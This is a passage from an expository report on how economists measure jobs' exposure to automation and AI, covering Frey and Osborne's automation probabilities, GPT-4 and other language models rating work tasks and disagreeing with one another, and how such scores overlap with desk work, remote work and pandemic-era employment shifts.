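| Paralegals | High risk | 40.3 | 26.3 | 13.7 |
| Lawyers | Low risk | 19.9 | 13.0 | 8.5 |

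Five of the six threatened occupations grew more slowly than employment as a whole. The exception was paralegals, whom Frey and Osborne had used as an example. They wrote that computers were already replacing paralegals while lawyers were fairly safe, but over the decade employment grew faster for paralegals than for lawyers.

The score correctly predicted that telemarketing would decline, and half of the jobs disappeared, but automation had little to do with it. According to the bureau's research, the main causes were "do not call" registries and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls.

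### Official forecasts and simple trends

The telemarketers' decline was also easy to predict without experts or a classifier, because the occupation had already lost more than a third of its jobs between 1999 and 2009. A forecast should be judged only by how much it improves on a baseline like this. Two obvious baselines are the government's own projections and a continuation of past trends.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projections also served as a rough baseline for Blinder's index. The bureau's economists start from expected employment in each industry, then adjust the mix of occupations for past trends and for technologies that employers are adopting. Frey and Osborne took only the starting employment figures from the bureau's 2010–2020 file. In Handel's *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, the bureau's projections predicted changes in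 the sizes of the high-, medium- and low-risk groups over eight years better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities did. Handel expects the high-risk group's share of jobs to shrink by only 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030.

Handel worked for the bureau when he made this comparison. Frey and Osborne had said explicitly that they weren't forecasting the mix of occupations, so the comparison counts against how people used their scores more than against what they wrote.

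The official projections are not very impressive either. Maxim Massenkoff studied their record in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* The AI company Anthropic cites the paper in its own research on jobs and describes the projections as right about direction but adding little beyond a straight-line extension of past trends.

Handel's table of threatened occupations allows a rough check. For 24 of the 27, we can compare the official projection for 2008 to 2018 with a forecast that growth would repeat its 1999 to 2009 rate. The projection was closer to actual growth for 13 occupations and the repeated trend for 11. The trend was far too high for translators, whose number had tripled in the earlier decade. The projections greatly underestimated steep declines. They predicted a 3 percent drop in computer programmers, whose number fell 41 percent, after a 30 percent drop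 in the previous decade. The two sets of data cover slightly different workers and the list is not a random sample, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's description.

Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds on a larger scale that the bureau's projections are similarly cautious. They are usually right about the direction of change but have underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, the bureau expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23 percent, and it grew by 553 percent. Handel's more favorable assessment is based mostly on broad occupational groups and average skill requirements, where errors about single occupations cancel out. For Handel's 27 occupations combined, the bureau projected growth of 7.8 percent, almost exactly what happened.

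Cautious forecasts tend to do well because steep declines are rare. Handel followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018, and those that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs had employed about 6 percent of workers at the start. A forecast that whole occupations with nearly half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years was therefore far outside recent experience. It could still have been right, but it needed much stronger evidence than 70 labels from a workshop.

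### A probability without a date

Frey and Osborne could answer all these figures by pointing out that they never gave a date. They wrote only, and loosely, of "perhaps a decade or two", which runs until about 2033. Bender notes in *Why AI might not take your job just yet* that the predicted upheaval didn't happen, at least in the first decade.

The defence is valid against some critics. In a 2022 article, Handel treats the 47 percent as a forecast that total employment would fall by nearly half over twenty years, but Frey and Osborne made no such forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Handel quotes, took the study to mean that the number of US grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000. He read the probability of about 0.95 as the share of jobs that would disappear, but in Frey and Osborne's model it is the probability that the occupation as a whole is automatable.

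It works less well for the ranking. If the probabilities are a rough timeline, occupations with high probabilities should start to shrink before those with low ones, and five or eight years is long enough to look for signs of this. Coelli and Borland found a weak tendency in that direction, but the older categories explained it better.

Although the labels have no date, they could be challenged without waiting for later evidence. The experts were answering a question about state-of-the-art equipment, which in 2013 meant the equipment of 2013. Answering yes for taxi drivers or dishwashers meant claiming that the technology more or less existed, given enough data. Brooks asked how many robots were then doing grounds maintenance, or had realistically demonstrated it, and answered zero to both.

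Frey and Osborne thought occupations requiring a high degree of creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated "in the next decades", and they expected social intelligence to remain a barrier to automation for at least a decade or two. Ten years later, Fortune reported, they reconsidered whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) examines how far language models and robotics have since eased the bottlenecks Frey and Osborne identified. In a related presentation, Broady points out that writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service are now among the occupations most exposed to AI, and that Frey and Osborne had rated many of these as relatively safe.

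Frey and Osborne's discussion of programming was more perceptive than their scores. They predicted that algorithms trained on large databases of code would learn to write programs and would probably surpass human programmers eventually. But their classifier used only the nine variables, and it rated science and engineering jobs as fairly safe because they require originality.

The deeper problem is that the probabilities have no date, so no outcome can count against them. Frey and Osborne noted that one can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only once it has been computerised, "at some indeterminate point in the future". The disappearance of an occupation would therefore count as support for its estimate, while its survival would leave the question open. If the probabilities had a date, they could be checked like weather forecasts. About nine in ten of the occupations rated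 at 0.9 should have become automatable by that date, and a much lower proportion would show that the scores were too high.

Many users added their own dates to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Handel cites a 2015 International Labour Organization report that put 56 percent of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries at high risk of displacement "over the next decade or two". Someone deciding in 2013 whether to train as a paralegal needed a dated forecast like that, but the original study couldn't provide one, because a "high risk" rating was consistent with the occupation disappearing by 2020 or lasting for a whole working life.

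## GPT-4's task ratings and whether other raters agree

Frey and Osborne never put a date on their probabilities, and their experts judged whole occupations at once. Most studies of AI and jobs now use more definite scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It rated individual tasks against the language models of early 2023, using a definition of exposure that someone could in principle check by timing the task. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and *Science* published a version in 2024. They estimated that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half.

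### Half the time at the same quality

Mouchel and colleagues took their test of exposure from this study: whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Quality counts as unchanged if the recipient of the work would not notice or mind the model's help. Raters gave each task a label:

| Label | Meaning | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A model would not save half the time | Repairing equipment, demonstrating something in person | 0 |
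| E1 | A chatbot alone would save half the time | Translating text, summarising a medium-length document | 1 |
| E2 | A chatbot alone might not, but added software would | Searching a company's records, suggesting live replies to customer service agents | 0.5 |

Raters had a separate label for tasks that needed image software, which the team merged with E2. An occupation's score is then

$$\beta = \text{share of tasks rated E1} + 0.5 \times \text{share rated E2}$$

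Human raters labeled 76.5 percent of interpreters' and translators' tasks E1 and about 11.8 percent E2, so the score is 0.765 + 0.059, or 0.824. The 0.5 weight on E2 tasks hardly matters for this occupation, since full credit for added software would only raise the score to 0.88. It matters much more in occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, where the average human rating is 0.23 with no credit, 0.47 with half credit and 0.70 with full credit.

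The E2 label is also the loosest, because the rubric only requires that the software be "easy to imagine", so raters who can imagine more uses for software will give more E2s. In one of the rubric's worked examples, negotiating contracts, the suggested label is E2 because both sides could write down their positions and have a language model settle the dispute, though many people would have to accept the new tool.

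### People and GPT-4

Eloundou and colleagues rated 2,087 general work activities and some individual tasks, together with annotators who had reviewed language model outputs for OpenAI. They also had GPT-4 rate all 19,265 tasks. Some of the disagreement arose because the general activities are broad. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques and an online merchant emailing a confirmation.

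The table shows how well the ratings matched, and how well GPT-4's ratings matched those it gave under a slightly different prompt.

| What the raters had to agree on | People and GPT-4: agreement | Correlation | GPT-4 with two prompts: agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot alone is enough | 80.8% | 0.223 | 91.1% | 0.611 |
| Which of the three labels applies | 65.6% | 0.591 | 76.0% | 0.705 |
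| Whether the task is exposed at all | 82.1% | 0.654 | 82.4% | 0.680 |

The 80.8 percent agreement in the first row mostly reflects tasks that a chatbot can't do. People gave an E1 to about 15 percent of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14 percent. Two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 75 percent of the time, so the kappa is only about 0.23. The same figures imply that only about 5 percent of tasks got an E1 from both, so people agreed with GPT-4 on roughly a third of the tasks it rated as directly exposed. As with the offshoring surveys, the totals were close even though the raters disagreed about which items to count.

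The kappa for the three labels together is about 0.44. This slightly overstates GPT-4's agreement, because the team had adjusted the prompt to bring GPT-4's answers closer to a sample of their own labels.

Occupational averages agree better than ratings of individual tasks, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. But GPT-4 rated every task as exposed to some degree in 86 occupations, while people did so in only 15.

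Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but had little experience of most of the occupations. They also reported that GPT-4's labels changed with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt and the choice of examples, and that weighting tasks without regard to their importance gave some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. They doubted whether a list of tasks can fully describe an occupation, and wrote that if it can't, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". They treated neither set of ratings as the truth and presented the human ones as their main results, but many later studies have used GPT-4's ratings instead.

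### Newer models, same tasks

If GPT-4's ratings measure exposure well, other models given the same instructions should produce similar ratings. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the original rubric and task descriptions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Pairs of models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent across models, and the share of occupations classed as highly exposed ranged from 3 to 51 percent.

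The two ranges are easy to confuse. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) gives the 14 to 51 percent range as the share of occupations that are highly exposed.

Ratings of a single occupation can vary widely between models. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists are 10 percent exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50 percent according to GPT-5 and 80 percent according to Claude. Claude also gave high scores to many managers and supervisors, from chief executives to factory floor supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low ones. This gap seems to reflect different interpretations of what it would mean for AI to help with managing people, rather than different estimates of how well chatbots write or calculate.

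Other studies find much better agreement, at least on how jobs rank. Henseke, Davies and colleagues, in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models from three developers rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. They lowered the threshold from half the time to a quarter and asked for a probability for each label instead of a single label. They then weighted the ratings by how important 5,784 surveyed workers said each activity was in their own jobs.

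The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. The models' average scores differed much less, from 0.29 to 0.46, which means that many jobs must score close to the cutoff.

Henseke and colleagues also varied one feature of the rating process at a time. A value of 1 in the table means that two sets of ratings put all the combinations of activity and occupation in the same order and the same distance apart.

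| What changed between two ratings | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Only the random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Small changes to the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Developer | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Running the same model again is a poor check on its ratings because it mostly reproduces the first answer. A newer version from the same company may differ from the original as much as a competitor's model does.

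Two further studies found good agreement between models. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models from three developers rated how feasible it would be for AI to learn each task by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Their occupation scores correlated at about 0.97, and their average scores ranged from 29 to 33 out of 100. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated Chinese job advertisements, and a single model's exposure ratings had a reliability of 0.81.

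Yin said that the rankings in the Northwestern study "barely correlate with each other", which is hard to reconcile with these results unless the rubric matters as much as the model. Henseke and colleagues found some direct evidence that it does. When they gave one of their nine models the original rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with its own ratings under the new rubric, a lower correlation than between any two of the nine models. The original rubric requires a single label even for partly exposed tasks, and its E2 label depends on software that the rater has to imagine. A clearer rubric probably removes much of the disagreement about ranking, but it would not establish how many jobs are "highly exposed", which is the number that headlines use.

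### A description of early 2023

Newer models might also give different ratings because AI has improved. The original rubric described a system that could take in about 2,000 words of text, knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it, and couldn't see images. Looking up a current fact online counted as added software. When the rating began, the models available to the public were from the GPT-3.5 family.

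AI systems in late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for their November 2026 index around a chatbot that can plan, browse the web and work in standard office software through the worker's own account. Many tasks that deserved an E2 in 2023 should therefore now be an E1. The results are consistent with this: when only direct exposure counts, more workers are exposed under the main version of their index than under GPT-4's ratings.

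However, it finds fewer exposed tasks when those that need added software get half credit. AI has not become less useful since 2023, so the lower count must come from the method. The seven models had to break each task into parts and label the task by its most time-consuming part, so a task did not count as exposed if AI could speed up only a small part of it. Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted the combined scores to match observed use of Claude, which moved them closer to the most cautious model's scores.

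Comparing ratings from older and newer models is therefore an unreliable way to measure AI progress. In the British study, the average exposure rating fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then 0.29 over three generations of Google's models. With OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. In the study by Yin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 gave the lowest average and Claude 4.5 the highest. Both models were released in 2025, so AI progress can hardly explain the gap between them.

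Researchers are still using the 2023 scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026) uses GPT-4's ratings as its primary measure. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings through academic, industry and government studies and found that later work often left out the original warnings. They also put the gap between GPT-4 and current systems at 26 percent on an index of AI capabilities, but the index's scale is arbitrary, so that figure means little. The changes in the rubric give a better idea of how much more AI can do now.

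Old scores are still useful for studying what happened to jobs in 2023 and 2024. The raters in early 2023 could not have known the outcome, which was also the advantage of Dingel and Neiman's index in the pandemic, whereas the training data of a 2026 model may include reports of which occupations lost jobs. But the 2023 scores are less useful to a worker choosing a course today, or an official deciding where to spend training money, because they describe systems that hardly anyone would now choose to use.

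### How a rating becomes a result

Most people encounter these scores in studies that relate them to employment or pay. One disputed rating can change the result of such a study. Suppose two models both score clerks at 0.5 and cooks at 0.2, but the first scores managers at 0.2 and the second at 0.8. Over some period, employment rises by 3 percent for managers, falls by 3 percent for clerks and stays the same for cooks.

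On the best-fitting straight line, each extra 0.1 of exposure goes with employment growth that is 1.5 percentage points lower using the first model's scores, but 0.5 points higher using the second's. The employment data are the same in both cases, and the models disagree about only one of the three occupations.

Real data have hundreds of occupations, so a single rating matters less, but whole groups of ratings can shift together. When Yin and colleagues ran the same difference-in-differences regression with each model's scores, the size of the estimated effect on individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4. Across counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect on employment, while another's gave a positive effect that was not significant. The second model's scores therefore provide no clear evidence that AI either creates or destroys jobs.

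Some results change little when a different model does the rating. Henseke and colleagues found that after 2022, relative pay fell by about 2 percent for a job 50 percentiles higher in the exposure ranking. The estimates from the nine models ranged only from 1.8 to 2.2 percent. But the pay gap between more and less exposed jobs had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, so the models' agreement doesn't show that AI caused the fall.

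The results for job advertisements were much less stable. At first, the estimates from all nine models' scores showed advertisements falling in more exposed occupations. After the regression controlled for remote work, which overlaps heavily with AI exposure, seven models' scores gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones. The control probably removed most of the variation common to all the ratings, which score office jobs as more exposed than manual ones, and left the finer distinctions on which the ratings differ. Disagreement between the models accounted for about 5 percent of the statistical uncertainty in the pay estimate and 98 percent in the advertisement estimate. A researcher who used a single model could have reported either a precisely estimated increase or no effect, depending on the model.

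Ogut and Yin try to correct the problem by treating each published score as a distorted measure of one underlying exposure. With at least four scores, they can estimate how much the distortions differ and combine the scores into a single coefficient. For the five measures that passed their screen, allowing for these differences changes the combined estimate by only about 1.2 percent in either direction.

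### Judging its own reach

The charge that these scores are circular comes mainly from the worry that all the raters make the same mistakes. Yin and her co-authors write in the Northwestern article, "The technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach." A language model's rating of a task such as preparing a tax return is based largely on text about jobs and AI, including articles about which jobs AI will change, rather than on direct evidence of how long the task takes with the model's help.

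Henseke and colleagues set out the possible errors in an equation. The rating of a task by rater *r* is

$$G(r) = G^{*} + b + \delta(r) + u(r)$$

where *G\** is the task's true exposure, *b* is an error that all the raters share, δ is a habit of one particular model and *u* is a one-off error. Averaging several models reduces δ and *u*. In the British study it raised reliability from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for all nine. But it does nothing about *b*. If all nine models have absorbed the same exaggerated claims about AI and lawyers, their average will repeat the exaggeration with impressive consistency.

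Some evidence suggests that *b* isn't simply a language model's bias in favour of AI. The British index correlates almost equally with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings (0.758) and with GPT-4's (0.753). This evidence is limited, because the human raters had worked with OpenAI's models and had presumably read much of the same commentary. People can also make this kind of mistake without a language model, as Frey and Osborne's experts did.

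Observed AI use is a more independent check on the ratings. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports that tasks rated 1 account for 68 percent of observed Claude use and tasks rated 0 for 3 percent. Only about 15 percent of all tasks are rated 1, so the ratings evidently contain information about where chatbots are useful, though they can still be badly wrong about how much time AI saves.

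Another reply to the circularity objection is to give the raters evidence. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, from the team behind the open index, argues that a model should not rate tasks from memory alone. The index gives each model up to five relevant passages from a collection of about 53,000 news articles and research abstracts, along with facts about working conditions in the occupation. The evidence makes the ratings easier to inspect, but it mainly changed their level and did little to improve the ranking. News about AI can also be promotional. The adjustment to Claude use brings back some of the circularity, because Anthropic's measure of use is automatically zero for any task rated E0 in 2023.

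Benchmarks test AI systems on real work instead of asking for opinions about what they can do. Lund and colleagues describe the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects from real remote jobs. When it came out in 2025, the best AI agents completed only 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard. That figure is already old, but testers can run the same projects on each new system. The index is also a much harder test than the exposure rubric. An agent that fails to finish a project alone might still halve the time a person needs, so a low score on the index and a high exposure rating can both be correct.

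A trial with people would match the rubric most closely. Researchers would randomly assign workers to do a task with or without AI, time them, and ask judges who don't know who used AI to compare the quality of the work. Nobody could do this for all 19,265 tasks, and the results would apply only to the AI system in the trial. But with reliable trials of 100 tasks drawn at random, researchers could estimate how often a rater's labels are right to within about ten percentage points.

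## Do AI exposure scores measure AI or desk work in general?

Raters might all make the same mistake of scoring jobs by whether people do them at a desk, and averaging their scores can't remove an error they share. Chatbots handle text and code, so a rater who knew nothing else about AI could get most scores roughly right this way. The resulting index would look sensible and agree well with other indices, but it would also track anything else that affects desk jobs, including the move to remote work.

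Two indices from before ChatGPT make a useful contrast, because one follows desk work closely and the other hardly does.

### Abilities and patents

In 2021 Felten, Raj and Seamans, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, introduced the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE. It links ten applications of AI, such as speech recognition and language modelling, to the 52 human abilities that O*NET rates for each occupation. Adding up crowd workers' ratings of these links gives ability *j* an exposure *A*. The score of occupation *k* is then a weighted average

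$$\text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_j A_j\, L_{k,j}\, I_{k,j}}{\sum_j L_{k,j}\, I_{k,j}}$$

where *L* is the level of the ability that the job requires and *I* is its importance.

In an invented case with only two abilities, written comprehension has an exposure of 0.8 and physical strength has 0.1. An editor with weights of 20 and 2 on these abilities scores 0.74, and a roofer with weights of 4 and 16 scores 0.24. The exposures are the same for both jobs, so the whole difference in scores comes from O*NET's ratings of ordinary job requirements. The only information about AI in the index is the 52 values of *A*.

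Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured exposure with patents instead of people's judgements. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb took about 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents. A task scores high if its description contains pairs that are common in those patents. Webb first tested the method on software and industrial robots, and found that occupations with high exposure scores later lost employment and pay. Webb found low-wage jobs most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI.

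Economists have used the two indices side by side, even though the two rankings of occupations are almost unrelated. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, for example, calls them and a third index "different but complementary" ways to identify the tasks that AI can do.

### How much is left after ordinary job content

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, checked how much AIOE and GPT-4's task ratings contain besides ordinary job content. For 773 occupations, Rai compared both with three measures that have nothing to do with AI: an index of the cognitive ability a job requires, an index of the manual ability it requires, and an older measure of how routine the work is. The figures in brackets are squared correlations, which give the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line through the other can account for.

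| Compared with | AIOE | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 (72%) | 0.70 (49%) |
| Manual ability | −0.91 (83%) | −0.83 (69%) |
| Routine work | −0.33 (11%) | −0.30 (9%) |

The amount of manual ability a job requires can therefore, alone, predict most of the variation in either AI score. The choice of AI applications also has little effect on how AIOE ranks jobs. Rai found that a single underlying factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation across AIOE's applications, so an index built only on speech recognition would rank jobs much like one built only on language modelling.

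Some of the overlap with AIOE may come from shared inputs. AIOE is a weighted average of O*NET ability ratings, and an index of cognitive or manual ability probably draws on the same ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* lists a similar limitation, since the exposure scores and ratings of working conditions it compares both use O*NET. But shared inputs can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 rated written task descriptions rather than abilities, and its ratings still have a correlation of −0.83 with manual ability.

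Rai also found that occupations with higher AI scores pay more, but once Rai held cognitive content constant, higher scores went with lower pay for both AIOE and GPT-4's ratings. To see how this can happen, suppose a cook scores 0.1 and earns $18 an hour, a receptionist scores 0.4 and earns $17, a surgeon scores 0.6 and earns $120, and a translator scores 0.9 and earns $35. The two highest-scoring jobs pay much more than the other two. Yet if the cook and receptionist need similar cognitive ability, and so do the surgeon and translator, the higher-scoring job in each pair pays less.

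Some researchers had noticed that pay in AI-exposed occupations was already diverging from pay in other occupations before ChatGPT was released. Rai found that this pattern almost disappears after controlling for the cognitive content of the work, but not after controlling for how routine it is. The divergence therefore seems to reflect a trend in the pay of cognitive jobs.

However, if AI affects jobs because they are cognitive, holding cognitive content constant removes much of AI's effect along with any separate trend in cognitive work. Rai's results show that a study using these scores can mistake such a trend for an effect of AI, but they can't show that AI had no effect.

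### An index with no AI in it

Ogut and Yin found much the same overlap with a different method. They combined 232 O*NET attributes into the single dimension along which occupations differ most, without using any information about AI. The dimension runs from jobs that need reading, email and computers to jobs that need strength, dexterity and repair work. This ranking has a rank correlation of 0.91 with AIOE, and of 0.87 with a score that combines AIOE and four sets of language model ratings.

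They treat the match as a sign that the AI scores measure something real, while Rai treats a very similar match as a sign that the scores measure the wrong thing. Both readings are defensible, because the correlation shows only that the scores reliably separate office work from physical work, not how well they separate one office job from another.

*Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* reports that two ordinary O*NET descriptors, computer use and physical demand, together account for 85 percent of the variation in AIOE across 781 occupations. That is almost as much as 232 descriptors account for.

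This makes a common check on new scores, their correlation with existing ones, much less convincing. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) supports its score for AI agents with a rank correlation of 0.84 with AIOE across 193 occupations, which it takes as confirmation that both capture the same exposure to AI. Ogut and Yin's AI-free ranking has a higher correlation with AIOE, at 0.91. Repeating an analysis with several AI scores has the same limitation, because scores that all rank desk jobs high will tend to give the same result whether the cause is AI or something else about desk jobs.

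### Why Webb's index is different

Rai finds that Webb's index is almost uncorrelated with AIOE (0.03) and GPT-4's ratings (−0.03), and only weakly correlated with cognitive content (0.13). Its link with pay is modest and does not reverse when Rai controls for cognitive content. Ogut and Yin also find that Webb's index has little in common with the other AI scores. On a scale where 1 would mean that a score consists entirely of what the AI scores have in common, Webb's index is at 0.07 and the other five are between 0.90 and 0.96.

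Rai attributes the difference to how people build the scores. A crowd worker asked whether language modelling relates to "deductive reasoning" may rely on a general impression that computers do mental work, and a language model's task ratings may reflect the same impression. Matching patents to tasks is less affected by that impression, because the same verb and object have to appear in both texts. For example, a patent for detecting faults in machinery could raise the score of a maintenance worker who spends little time at a desk.

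But an index isn't valid just because it is unrelated to desk work. A column of random numbers would also be uncorrelated with cognitive content, and Rai notes that the validity of Webb's index remains untested. The evidence from software and robots supports Webb's method, but not its application to AI. The patents also predate ChatGPT, and they record what companies wanted to protect, which may differ from what works or what employers buy. If Webb's index does measure exposure to AI, it probably measures exposure to an earlier kind than today's chatbots and agents.

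### Overlap with remote work

AI scores also correlate with measures of remote work, as one would expect if both follow desk work. Gallacher (2024), in *Remote Work and AI*, compared AIOE with Dingel and Neiman's teleworkability index. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* made the same comparison for its own AI score, built from Chinese job advertisements. The table also includes two other correlations. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work using advertisements that offered it, and in *Digitised workflows* a language model rated how far each task was free of physical work. Gallacher reports shares of variation explained, so the table gives their square roots.

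| AI score | Remote-work measure | Compared across | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese job advertisements | Teleworkability index | 359 occupations | 0.54 (rank: 0.56) | *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* |
| Eloundou and colleagues' ratings | Share of advertisements offering remote work | 683 occupations | 0.77 (rank) | Lambert and Schindler |
| AIOE | No physical work, as rated by a language model | 782 occupations | 0.88 | *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* |
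| AIOE | Teleworkability index | 22 major occupational groups | 0.87 | Gallacher |
| AIOE | Teleworkability index | 247 industries | 0.85 | Gallacher |
| AIOE | Teleworkability index | 396 cities | 0.90 | Gallacher |

The lowest figure understates the overlap because the teleworkability index has only two values, yes and no, and a score with a bell-shaped distribution can have a correlation of at most about 0.8 with such a measure. Gallacher's figures probably overstate the overlap, because averaging over a whole industry or city hides the individual occupations that don't fit the pattern.

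Gallacher instead estimated how a single occupation's chance of being teleworkable changes with its AIOE score. The estimates imply a chance of about 24 percent for an occupation with an average score. The chance rises to about 73 percent at one standard deviation above the average and falls to about 4 percent at one standard deviation below it.

Lambert and Schindler's comparison comes closest to testing an AI index against what happened in the pandemic. Their remote-work measure is the share of each occupation's online job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week of remote or hybrid work. The advertisements come from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Unlike the teleworkability index, this share measures what employers did. The AI ratings date from 2023 and are not based on where people work, yet the two measures rank the 683 occupations in much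 the same order.

This is still an indirect test. Advertisements describe new openings, while most people who started working from home in the spring of 2020 stayed in the job they already had. Nobody seems to have tested an AI index against the household survey of May 2020, as Dey and colleagues did with the teleworkability index. The data exist, and the test would be useful and take little work. If an AI index predicted who worked from home about as well as the teleworkability index did, it would be hard to argue that studies of AI and jobs can ignore remote work.

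### What overlap does not prove

Even a perfect score for exposure to chatbots would correlate with remote work, since both need tasks that people can do on a computer. That wouldn't make the score invalid, just as a good measure of sunburn risk would still be valid even though it correlates strongly with time spent outdoors. The sunburn measure would mislead only if someone used it to explain a problem that being outdoors can also cause, such as hay fever.

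So we can't judge whether a score is valid from the size of the correlation alone. A rank correlation of 0.77 also leaves about 40 percent of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other, and that remainder may be information about AI or noise.

The ratings behind *Digitised workflows* give a more specific reason to suspect that exposure scores measure desk work in general. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated 18,796 tasks on five scales, including whether an AI agent could carry out the task through a computer screen and how far the task was free of physical work. These two can differ. For example, calling a distressed customer requires no physical presence, but an agent might do it badly. Yet when the ratings were averaged by occupation, the two scales had a correlation of 0.97. The model appears to have rated what an AI agent could do mostly by whether the task involved physical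 work. It gave all five ratings in a single reply, which may have made them more alike.

Other ratings distinguish more clearly between AI exposure and the need to be on site. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* rates tens of thousands of separate tasks and requirements, and finds that AI exposure has a correlation of only −0.28 with the need to be on site, compared with −0.75 with manual skill. When the same project averages its on-site ratings by occupation, however, they correlate at −0.69 to −0.74 with the published AI indices. Averaging by occupation may therefore hide some of the distinction between AI exposure and location that exists at the task level, though these figures don't compare the same pair of scores.

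### The placebo test of 2020

The year 2020 offers a placebo test for these scores because generative AI was not yet in ordinary workplaces. The test is cleaner for scores based on chatbots than for AIOE, which also covers older kinds of AI that some companies were already using. Still, no change in AI in the spring of 2020 was nearly as large or sudden as the pandemic.

Unemployment can clearly differ between workers with high and low AI exposure for reasons other than AI. Anthropic compared the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had no exposure, using a measure based partly on how people later used its model Claude. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed workers, who were more likely to have in-person jobs. Claude went on sale about three years later, so it could not have caused this difference.

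Payroll records show a similar divergence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2018, and sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's exposure ratings. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020. That relative gain had almost entirely disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

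Hiring fell sharply in the pandemic, but it fell less in the more exposed occupations, and fewer people than usual left them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to knowledge work being protected, and they warn that trends in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged before generative AI.

A study's starting date can therefore create an apparent effect of AI. A study that ran from mid-2020 to October 2022 would find that young workers in exposed occupations lost 13 points relative to their peers, before ChatGPT was released. Exposed occupations were also still struggling between the end of the lockdowns and ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) documents a decline in these occupations that was already under way before the release.

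Even a study with many years of data from before the pandemic can give a misleading estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employment in exposed occupations moves in line with employment in other occupations from 2015 to 2024, except that it is 2 percent higher in 2020 and 2021. The gap then averages 0.5 percent from 2015 to 2022 and is zero afterwards. A difference-in-differences estimate would show exposed occupations losing 0.5 percent of their employment after ChatGPT, even though their employment relative to other occupations is the same as in 2019.

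Something like this seems to have happened in Ogut and Yin's data. Their coefficients for the link between exposure and employment were 0.94 for 2020 and 0.56 for 2021, compared with an average of −0.35 before the pandemic. With all years included, employment in exposed occupations appears to fall after 2022. When they leave out 2020 and 2021, the estimate becomes slightly positive (0.042, with a standard error of 0.114). The apparent fall is poor evidence about AI because it depends on two years of lockdowns and remote work.

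Even a perfectly accurate AI score would fail the placebo test, because the jobs that suit a chatbot are mostly jobs that people could keep doing in a pandemic. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the scores are wrong. The problem is the comparison between exposed and unexposed workers. Bartenders can't show what would have happened to accountants without AI if the pandemic affected the two groups so differently.

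The test is also of little help in estimating the size of any later effect. An exposed occupation could have gained from remote work in 2020 and lost from AI in 2025. To attribute a later change to AI, a researcher would have to show that it is larger than the reversal of the earlier one, has different timing, or falls on different workers. Passing the test would not prove much either, since random numbers would usually pass it.

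### AI really does act on desk work

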